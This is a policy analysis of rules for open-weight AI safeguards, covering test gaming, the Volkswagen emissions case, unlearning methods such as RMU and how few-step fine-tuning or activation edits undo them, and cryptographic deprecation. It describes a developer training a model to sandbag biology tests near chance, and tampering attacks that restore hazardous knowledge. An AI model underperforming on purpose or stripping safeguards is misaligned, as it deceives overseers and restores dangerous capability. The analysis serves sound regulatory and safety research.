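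A safeguard can score better on a performance test without working better, even when everyone is honest. Developers try many versions of a safeguard and keep the one that scores best, but some versions score well because of a quirk of the test. Somebody can also raise the score on purpose without improving what it is meant to measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant with four kinds of failure, only one of which involves people trying to game the measure. Penalties may deter deliberate gaming, but they do little when a developer sincerely believes that its safeguard works.

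*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the problem with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

For a safeguard, the measured score M would be its resistance in the official test, the quality people want, G, would be its resistance to real attackers, and the discrepancy ξ would be the amount by which the test overstates that resistance. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a safeguard's lead in the test is real. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, though its resistance to real attackers will probably be lower than its score suggests. But if ξ sometimes takes far more extreme values than G does, the top scores are mostly due to ξ, and among the best scorers a higher score tends to go with a lower G. TAR's unstable opening steps, which protected the model mainly against attacks with particular settings,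 look like a large ξ.

### Tuning a safeguard to a weak attack

An experiment in *TamperBench* shows how far honest tuning can go. The researchers weakened their usual fine-tuning attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. They searched 40 combinations of settings for the strongest attack within those limits, then adjusted the settings of two safeguards, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist it. Booster trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect on it. The researchers then searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the tuned models.

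Under the weak attack, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full attack, every version of both safeguards, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

The paper presents this as a sign that its software can help people find better safeguards. That is fair, since the tuned versions also did less damage to general ability in five of six cases. But the result should worry a regulator. If a rule had set the weak attack as its test and 0.1 as its limit, Qwen3-8B with Booster would have passed, even though anyone willing to run a longer attack with more harmful data could have undone the safeguard.

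An attacker may only need to run the same attack for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) took six safeguards that worked against the attack used to evaluate them, then continued that attack, with the same settings, for three full passes through the data. It attributes the erosion of these defences to the continued training alone. A developer can choose a safeguard that lasts just beyond the official budget, but an attacker can keep training past that point.

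A published list of attacks would encourage every developer to repeat the *TamperBench* tuning exercise for each listed attack. This would probably take much less work than inventing a better safeguard, and the engineers would have no reason to consider it cheating. Attackers could also read the list and start with attacks that aren't on it.

A dishonest developer could train a model to choose wrong answers on four-option biology questions while leaving it able to answer the same questions in ordinary conversation. Testers might notice a score well below the 25% expected from guessing, so a careful developer would aim for that score.

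### Volkswagen's two sets of instructions

Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. Christopher Grundler of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained the method to the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2015. The cars' software detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down or off in ordinary driving.

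The regulators learned of this through outside research. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what three diesel cars emitted on real roads. The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), later put the contract's value at about $69,000 and named the cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They had fitted portable instruments to the cars and driven five routes in California, including city streets, motorways and a mountain road.

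| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below 1, except about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, but the gap between road and laboratory emissions was large enough that the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked questions. Grundler testified that Volkswagen offered several plausible technical explanations during 2014 and recalled cars that December for a software change. CARB then tested the supposed fix and found emissions were still high. Volkswagen officially admitted the deception on 3 September 2015.

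The first formal accusation against Volkswagen covered about 482,000 cars. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* said they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The total later rose to about 590,000 cars, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, on top of earlier settlements.

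The EPA changed its testing within a week of the accusation. Bunker's (2015) letter to all manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told them to expect additional tests under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use, and warned that these could delay approval. Grundler refused to describe the tests, telling reporters that manufacturers "don't need to know" (Good Morning America, *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*). The EPA did not need a new law for these tests because the letter relied on an existing regulation.

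The regulator had also seen this tactic before. According to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, in the 1990s the makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet the emissions limit at the speeds and loads used in the official test. After long enough on the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel but polluted more. The makers disputed that this was illegal and settled in 1998 for $83 million.

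### The side of the car that nobody tested

The other case from cars involved no deception. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rates cars in crash tests. It isn't a regulator, but manufacturers want its awards. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. By 2016 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those had then earned the top rating, "good".

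For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), its engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side instead.

| Result on the passenger's side | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and the door came open. According to IIHS's rating page for the model, *Small overlap front*, Toyota had strengthened only the driver's-side structure. Seven models are a small sample. The engineers thought the slight differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between crashes, but the differences in the RAV4 and Rogue were far too large for that.

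IIHS had partly intended this. It had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner, which made sense because every car has a driver. To fix the problem, it added a passenger-side test and, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported, required an acceptable or good result for its highest award in 2018. Ten midsize cars earned a good rating when the programme began.

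Two of the SUVs also did well when the engineers crashed them on the passenger's side in an older test that uses a wider part of the front. IIHS thought this was because countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to protect both sides. Two crashes are a small sample, but they suggest open-weight safeguards might be sturdier if several governments tested them in different ways.

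Visual inspection could not have reliably replaced the crash test. The Forester and CX-5 seemed symmetrical with their bumper covers off, but their passenger sides gave way much more than their driver sides. An inspector checking for a required practice would have the same difficulty distinguishing two filters with similar written descriptions.

### Why flexibility invites gaming

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that people have praised performance rules mainly on theoretical grounds, and that such rules can work poorly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Letting firms choose their methods makes these rules efficient but also lets firms game them. His summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, explains that a firm will choose the method that suits it best, and that the cheapest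 way to pass a test may do little for the test's purpose.

He also warns of tunnel vision, where a firm meets the rule's goal at the expense of something the rule left out. US regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, so they left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, a safeguard that made a model refuse harmless biology questions could drive frustrated researchers to use a copy with the safeguard removed.

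Coglianese concedes that firms can game any type of rule, and thinks performance rules may make some kinds of gaming more likely. The second claim seems right for cars, where an inspector can find a missing catalytic converter, but it is much less obvious for training data.

### Following a mandate without making a model safer

There are at least three ways a developer can comply with a loosely written mandate, document everything truthfully and still publish a dangerous model.

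| Method | What the developer does | What it can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal filter | Sets the threshold so that the filter removes only the most blatant documents | It screened the whole training set |
| Narrow definition | Treats a short list of named pathogens as hazardous and keeps papers on their close relatives | It removed everything that met its definition |
| Fragile unlearning | Uses a method that a little further training will undo | The model's hazard score fell sharply |

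Fragile unlearning could look especially impressive in a developer's paperwork if the developer had to report only scores from before any attacks. The unlearning method RMU, for instance, brought a model's hazardous-biology score close to the level of random guessing, but fine-tuning attacks then undid most of the effect.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a developer could run the required unlearning, record the result, and then reverse the unlearning, perhaps unknowingly, during the routine training that prepares a model for customers. A mandate should therefore require a check on the published weights.

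The evidence that developers would do these things on purpose is weaker than the evidence about cars. No government has yet required filtering or unlearning, so no developer has had the chance to game such a mandate. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant its filter for gpt-oss to have little effect, but a developer that intended this could have produced much the same paperwork.

A gamed mandate is also harder to punish than a gamed test. When Volkswagen's software was discovered, prosecutors had a clear violation because US law forbids devices that defeat emissions controls. But if a mandate lets developers choose a definition, a developer that chooses a narrow one has broken no law, and the regulator can only tighten the definition for the next model.

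### What secret and varied tests cost developers

The most direct way to prevent a developer from tuning its safeguard to the test attacks is to keep the attacks secret. The same approach works for a filtering mandate if the regulator runs the developer's filter on a private set of hazardous documents. But a company may then spend millions of dollars on training without knowing exactly how its model will be tested, and small companies are least able to bear that risk.

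The regulator can reduce this drawback by publishing the attacker's budget, the pass mark and the broad types of attack, while withholding the exact settings and data. Developers would then know how strong an attacker to prepare for. The EPA did something similar when it kept its extra tests secret but confined them to conditions of normal use.

Secrecy also makes a verdict hard to challenge. A developer can't dispute the result or fix the weakness unless the regulator reveals which attack succeeded. But revealing an attack ends its secrecy, and with only a handful of large developers, the regulator would soon run out of secret attacks. The regulator could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its attack list before testing begins, then revealing old attacks as it retires them. Developers could then confirm that nobody had changed the list to catch a particular company.

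Drawing attacks at random from a larger pool keeps them secret for longer, but makes the result depend partly on luck. Suppose the pool holds 20 attacks and a developer has tuned its safeguard to withstand 15 of them. If testers draw five, the developer has a 19% chance of facing only attacks it has prepared for. If they draw ten, the chance is below 2%. If another developer's safeguard fails against only two of the 20, it would pass a five-attack test 55% of the time, so two identical models could easily get opposite verdicts. This is unfair, but less so than it looks, because the rule requires a model to survive every attack within the budget, so both models should have failed. Running all 20 attacks would remove the luck but require more testing.

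Varying the tests is the easiest improvement and does the least harm to predictability. Testers can change the order of the training texts, the learning rate, the software and the number of steps within ranges that the regulator publishes. A developer can prepare by varying the same settings in its own tests, which would make the safeguard sturdier, as the regulator wants. However, varying the settings still won't reveal a type of attack that nobody thought to include.

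Outside testers might think of it, and the West Virginia researchers show how useful such testers can be. They would need access to the unpublished weights, however, and a developer may reasonably object to giving that access to a team with ties to a competitor. The developer could be allowed to veto a few teams, but if it picked its own testers, it would be tempted to choose lenient ones.

After release, any laboratory can download the model and attack it without permission. This kind of testing led to repairs for cars, and the EPA was still approving fixes for Volkswagen's diesels in 2018, but for published weights it can lead only to penalties and better rules. Developers could reasonably object to being punished for failing against an attack invented after release. A fair rule would penalise a developer for concealing a known weakness or for failing against attacks within the published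 ranges, and would treat newer attacks as a reason to change the test.

The penalties need to be substantial, because a rule can itself make cheating more profitable. Reynaert and Sallee's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a study of how carmakers game fuel-consumption ratings, estimates that a corrective policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all the others are honest. It also finds that gaming can benefit buyers when the policy is strict, even buyers who are fooled. If the same holds for AI models, regulators can't count on customers to complain about weak safeguards, because most customers want a capable model and will never attack it.

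### Which rule is harder to game

How easily a rule can be gamed depends mostly on how much it leaves to the developer. A filtering mandate is easiest to game when the developer chooses the filter, the threshold and the definition of a hazardous document. It is much harder to game when the regulator supplies all three and can inspect the training data, because the developer would then have to commit fraud by concealing text or falsifying records. Such a mandate is more realistic for biology than for cybersecurity, where hazardous text is harder to define.

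A performance test is easiest to game when the attacks are few, public and fixed. A tightly written filtering mandate is then probably safer, because removing hazardous text does at least some good, while a safeguard tuned to a weak test may do none. The test is harder to game than the mandate when independent testers get the final weights before release, vary the settings and design new attacks for the specific safeguard. A regulator with a small staff and no access to training data can't run such tests or verify the filtering, so it should hire outside testers before relying on a passing result or a filtering log.

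## What a rule requiring unlearning would have locked in

A tightly written mandate is hard to game, but it can commit every developer to a technique that later fails. Unlearning shows this risk, because one method looked ready for adoption in the spring of 2024 and no longer did a year later. No government required the method, so this section applies a hypothetical rule to the real experiments and their dates.

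### How RMU works and why it looked ready

Li and colleagues published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in March 2024, in the same paper as the WMDP benchmark. RMU is a short round of extra training on a finished model. A program feeds the model hazardous text *h* and harmless text *s*, and adjusts the weights to minimise:

‖A′(*h*) − *c*·*u*‖² + α‖A′(*s*) − A(*s*)‖²

A′ stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and A for those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction *u*, so the later layers receive noise, and *c* sets how far they are pushed. The second term penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, and α balances the two terms. The training changes only three layers, so it takes little compute even for large models.

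One version of the paper calls the method CUT, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats as another name for RMU. That version calculates the direction by comparing the activations for "You are a novice" with those for "You are an expert". It reports these results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (guessing gets 25%) | 65.5% | 29.3% |
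| Hazardous cybersecurity (guessing gets 25%) | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| General knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Conversation, out of 10 | 7.33 | 7.20 |
| Introductory virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |

None of the three rival methods in the paper got the biology score below 43%. The new method also passed two harder checks. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations recovered the answers barely better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke an ordinary 34-billion-parameter model within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The jailbreak test used only one prompt from each subject.

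A regulator in 2024 could have found unlearning attractive. The benchmark and code were free, the training was short, and the method produced a clear before-and-after figure that an inspector could record. The main visible drawback was for students and doctors, since the model had lost introductory virology along with the dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues also warned in the paper that the method, which they had designed for closed models, does not prevent relearning in open ones. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its hazardous knowledge came back. A regulator who read the whole paper would have had good reason not to mandate the method for open weights. The abstract omitted the warning and suggested that unlearning "may be a concrete path" to reducing malicious use.

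### How little training brought the knowledge back

A model that regained hacking knowledge after fine-tuning on hacking texts might only have learned the subject again. Four later studies tested how much an attacker could recover with very little training, or with text that did not contain the answers.

In June 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues described "benign relearning" in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the subjects, and removed any passage that answered a test question. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on this text and had GPT-4 grade the models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict chosen text badly, had cut one model's average score to 1.27. A single pass through the background text raised it to 6.2, close to the original model's score.

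RMU did somewhat better in this study. The researchers easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material, but could not get it to complete sentences on the subject. An optimistic regulator might have concluded that only the older methods were broken.

That reading became hard to defend in September 2024, when Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

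| What the researchers did to the RMU model | Hazardous-biology score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuned it on 10 examples from a harmless set that excluded the hazardous papers | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuned it on 5 examples of the hazardous text | 62.4% |
| Deleted a small set of weights | 54.0% |
| Removed certain directions from its activations, leaving the weights alone | 64.7% |
| Original model, before unlearning | 64.4% |

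The team also trained a copy of the original model to refuse hazardous questions. The same 10 harmless examples brought that copy back to 57.0%, so on this test RMU was no more durable than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, followed in October with a cleaner design. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts, for up to six passes, and tested it on 157 others. They measured:

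recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including RMU. Retraining could not have taught the model the 157 test facts, so it must still have had most of them.

Recovery rates fell below 35% for two of the three methods when the researchers tested invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning, though RMU's stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added this way are easier to remove. A developer who tests unlearning on planted facts could therefore overestimate how well it works on real ones.

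Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, widened the test in February 2025 to eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. They also gave each method an unlearning score, calculated before any attack:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous score − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

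A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 0.96 | 26% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 65% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 67% |
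| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 36% |

The two methods that scored best before the attack lost almost all their effect under it. A single step of fine-tuning, on a batch of 64 examples, raised the hazardous score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR held up, but the model's output was often not fluent. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a mid-2025 talk on this work, Casper (2025) said the best methods then available could resist something like dozens of fine-tuning examples.

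### Suppressed and removed knowledge

These results suggest that unlearning had stopped the models from using their knowledge without taking it out of the weights. Deeb and Roger give a precise test of the difference. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had instead dated from 1949, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols, with θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer, the mutual information is zero:

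I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but the attacks give indirect evidence. Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's full score by altering only its activations. Since this added no biological knowledge, the answers must have been in the weights already.

Hu and colleagues used a toy example to study how unlearned knowledge returns. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model supplied "Mark" every time if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but apparently left the link between them intact.

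Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Testing the models' outputs before this fine-tuning could not have distinguished them, and comparing a model's scores before and after unlearning has the same weakness.

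### A rule written in July 2024

Suppose a government had adopted this rule in July 2024 and reviewed it every two years: *Before publishing the weights, the developer must apply a recognised unlearning method to hazardous biology, and report the model's scores on WMDP-Bio and a general test before and after unlearning.* RMU would have been the obvious choice of method.

| Date | Event | Months since the rule |
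|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Li and colleagues publish RMU and concede that fine-tuning undoes it | −4 |
| June 2024 | Hu and colleagues restore knowledge that other methods had suppressed | −1 |
| July 2024 | The rule takes effect | 0 |
| September 2024 | Łucki and colleagues undo most of RMU with 10 harmless examples | 2 |
| October 2024 | Deeb and Roger recover at least 88% of earlier accuracy | 3 |
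| February 2025 | Che and colleagues break every method that keeps the model useful | 7 |
| August 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues publish evidence that filtering lasts much longer | 13 |
| July 2026 | First scheduled review | 24 |

Throughout those two years, developers could have truthfully reported much the same result, that the model's hazardous-knowledge score fell from about 65% to 29% while its general knowledge barely changed. The rule would not have required them to test the model again after fine-tuning it on ten examples. By October 2024 the regulator would have known that such a report gave very little information about a downloaded copy, but would still have had to accept it. All ten of the 2025 model families that Casper and colleagues examined would have fallen under the rule after the evidence against RMU appeared and before the rule's first review.

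A rule requiring unlearning would have left honest users with models that were bad at introductory virology, while an attacker could have restored the missing knowledge in minutes. Developers who filtered their training data would have had to apply unlearning as well.

However, the rule might not have made anyone less safe. Those ten families appeared without any such requirement, and a model with fragile unlearning is no more dangerous than the same model without it. Lock-in does harm when officials treat the report as a reason to allow a release they would otherwise have blocked, or when the rule replaces a better one. No government was close to requiring tampering tests in 2024, so it is not obvious that the rule would have displaced such a requirement.

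### Whether demand would have improved the method

Defenders of mandates can reply that requiring a technique by law creates customers who pay for improvements to it. Unlearning had room to improve, and two newer approaches have lasted much longer under attack.

Lee and colleagues, in June 2025, started from their finding about imitation. They applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a second model, with random starting weights, to copy its outputs. The copy picked up the wanted abilities and left most of the suppressed ones behind, and in some cases it resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Training a full copy is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

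damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

When α is 0, the model keeps its weights, and as α rises towards 1, the model becomes closer to an untrained one. Training the damaged model to copy the unlearned one then repairs it. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect filtering while using 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, an advantage over filtering, which requires classifying every document. The main tests removed either Korean or multiplication and division from small models, though the team also reports better resistance on WMDP.

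The other approach confines hazardous knowledge to a removable part of the model during training, an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024). Shilov and colleagues improved it in December 2025. They reserved some of the model's components for biology and let text labelled as biology change only those components. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. An attacker then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering was equally resistant, but the new method coped better with mislabelled documents, because the model tended to store what it learned from unlabelled biology text in the reserved components anyway. The method slowed training by about 6%.

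Two 2026 papers are also encouraging, though less directly relevant to open weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of the relearning problem to repetitive phrasing in the unlearning text, and finds that varying the phrasing consistently suppresses relearning. *DUET* trains a model to imitate another model that has been instructed to avoid a subject. A prompt telling the trained model to ignore its instructions raised its score on forgotten Harry Potter questions only from 6.0 to 7.3, while the score of the model that relied on written instructions rose from 4.5 to 37.6. That is good protection against prompts, but someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model.

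The July 2024 rule would have done little to encourage the two more durable approaches. RMU satisfied the rule with at most about 1,000 small batches of training. The damage-and-repair method would cost roughly $2.5 million to $3.4 million for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, without making the developer's report look any better. Shilov and colleagues' method might not have counted, because it acts during training. The rule would have created demand for cheap ways to lower scores measured before any attack, and researchers were already supplying them. For example, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) refines RMU by choosing more carefully which activations to disturb. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods that change the weights still rest on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge remains.

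A mandate could have rewarded durability by requiring the developer to also report the score after retraining. Even that might not have been enough. Casper and colleagues say there may be fundamental limits to how deeply any method can remove knowledge from a finished model.

### What a technique should show before a rule names it

The relearning studies suggest a standard that a regulator could apply before naming any technique. It would compare the treated model with one that never learned the subject:

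relearning ratio = hazardous text needed to restore the treated model / hazardous text needed to teach the untrained one

A ratio near 1 means the treated model has about as little knowledge of the material as a model never trained on it. Measured against Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model, RMU has a ratio of 13/92, or about 0.14, and their own method has a ratio of 1. A regulator should be suspicious of a ratio far above 1, because the technique may be obstructing the training process, as TAR did, and somebody may find a way around the obstruction.

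This test should use knowledge from the model's original training, because Deeb and Roger's planted birthdays were so misleading. Outside attackers should also try training the model on harmless text, and on text about some facts while the testers ask about others. They should repeat the test on models of several sizes so the regulator can see whether the ratio falls as models grow.

The technique should also survive about a year of public attacks. RMU would have failed this test, since its four main critiques all appeared within eleven months of the original paper. A year is a long delay for a technique that works, but developers could use it voluntarily in the meantime. Neither of the newer approaches is ready to be mandated. Shilov and colleagues' largest test used a model with 254 million parameters, and Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment used one with 100 million, while the open-weight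 models that worry governments have hundreds of billions.

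## How a failed technique is withdrawn from a rule

A rule that names a technique needs a way to remove it, because a technique that survives a year of public attacks can still fail in its third year. Formally withdrawing an approved method, called deprecation, requires a trigger, someone with the authority to act, stages with dates, and a decision about products already in use.

The US government has long experience withdrawing failed algorithms for protecting its data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves algorithms for federal agencies and sets the dates on which approval ends. Private companies can choose to follow its list.

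### Four labels for an algorithm

NIST keeps the list in SP 800-131A. The 2019 edition, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky), defines four labels.

| Label | What an agency may do with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use it, since NIST knows of no security risk when agencies follow the guidance |
| Deprecated | Use it, but accept some risk |
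| Disallowed | Nothing new: it may no longer protect data |
| Legacy use | Only read or check data that it already protects |

The same algorithm can have different labels for different uses. The 2019 edition deprecated encryption with the stronger form of Triple DES, an old encryption method, through the end of 2023 and disallowed it after that. It labeled decryption as legacy use because agencies still had to read their old files. Through 2023, agencies could keep encrypting with Triple DES in existing applications but could not build it into new ones. To reduce the risk while agencies replaced the method, the edition let one set of keys protect no more than 2²⁰ blocks of data, or about 8 megabytes.

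### Three withdrawals

Triple DES was a stopgap for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977. DES scrambled data with a 56-bit key, so an attacker had at most 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) keys to try. Critics immediately said this was too few. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proved them right with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. NIST confined DES to older systems in 1999 and withdrew it in May 2005. Triple DES lasted much longer, and Barker (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, counts 23 years for the full move to its successor, AES, which NIST had standardised in 2001.

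SHA-1 turns a document of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, which people sign in place of the document. If a forger can make two documents with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Researchers described a theoretical way to do this in 2005. According to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022), NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for most digital signatures in 2013, and the attack became practical in 2017. This is close to the best result deprecation can achieve, because NIST disallowed most of the most exposed use four years before anyone could exploit it.

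The rest of the withdrawal has been slow. In August 2015 NIST was still telling agencies to stop signing with SHA-1. It plans to end all protective uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, and will keep the specification available after that for handling older data. NIST (2022) announced that any validated product that still has SHA-1 as an approved algorithm will then move to a historical list. RSA Conference gives backward compatibility as a main reason weak algorithms survive, because a system that drops the old method can't communicate with one that still depends on it.

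The third algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated random numbers that software uses to make secret keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, helped develop it, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the algorithm's constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output, but NIST left it on the list. Threatpost reports that the algorithm was also the default generator in BSAFE, a software library used in many encryption products.

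NIST acted only in September 2013, when the press reported on the subject after leaks about the NSA. It immediately advised against using the algorithm. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft standard, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST 2014). It made the removal final in June 2015.

| Algorithm | First serious public evidence | Approval ended | Time between |
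|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1998, a machine finds a key in 56 hours | 2005 | 7 years |
| SHA-1 for signatures | 2005, theoretical attack | 2013 | 8 years |
| SHA-1 for all new protection | 2005, theoretical attack | End of 2030 (planned) | 25 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2007, possible back door | 2015 | 8 years |

The starting dates are debatable. DES lasted 28 years if the count starts from the first complaints about its key. The totals are similar, but the delays had different causes. With DES and SHA-1, most of the time was spent replacing a method built into a great many systems. With Dual_EC_DRBG, six of the eight years passed before NIST, the responsible agency, did anything. Once NIST had decided, the change was fairly easy, because the standard contained three other generators and most of the affected products already included one. NIST published a list of those products and told buyers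 to ask their vendors to change the setting.

### The hurry of December 2026

A much larger replacement is now under way. A powerful enough quantum computer would break the main algorithms that computers use to agree on secret keys and sign documents, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards meant to resist such an attack. NIST has proposed to deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026). The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires the most important civilian federal systems to switch sooner, by the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and by the end of 2031 for signatures.

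On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch even faster to quantum-resistant encryption. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods. Both now plan to make their own switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

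Officials could speed up the timetable without telling the public which algorithm was weak, because a replacement that didn't share the weakness was already on the approved list. A regulator of model safeguards could not do the same if it had approved only one technique.

However, some of the damage can no longer be repaired. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now. If they can decrypt those messages later, upgrading the sender's software won't help. This is the closest parallel in cryptography to the position of a developer whose weights people have already downloaded.

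### Password rules that outlived the advice

NIST can withdraw its own advice, but not other bodies' copies of it. Security guidance long encouraged organisations to make people change passwords regularly, often every 90 days, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2010 Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, at the University of North Carolina, tested this practice on passwords from more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given a user's earlier password, they could work out a later one within seconds in 41% of cases, because people made predictable changes such as raising the number at the end.

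In June 2017, NIST reversed its position on routine password changes and advised organisations to force a change only when they had evidence that somebody had obtained the password. In 2025 it prohibited routine changes for those who follow its guidelines. The version of the payment card industry's security standard that required a change every 90 days nevertheless stayed in force until March 2024. Under its successor, where a password is the only protection, organisations must either require a change every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of each account.

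For nearly seven years, then, a shop that took card payments could have to go against NIST's advice in order to pass its audit. The same could happen if procurement offices, insurers and foreign regulators each copied an approved model safeguard into their own rules. They would do better to refer to the current version of the list, so that one amendment takes effect everywhere, though they would then depend on someone else to keep it up to date.

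### California's microstamping law

A mandate can also name a technique before anyone uses it commercially. Microstamping engraves a tiny code inside a pistol, usually on the firing pin, so that each shot stamps the code on the cartridge case and police can trace the gun. In California, dealers can sell a new handgun only if its model is on a state roster. A 2007 law required microstamping on any new semiautomatic pistol added to the roster from 2010 on.

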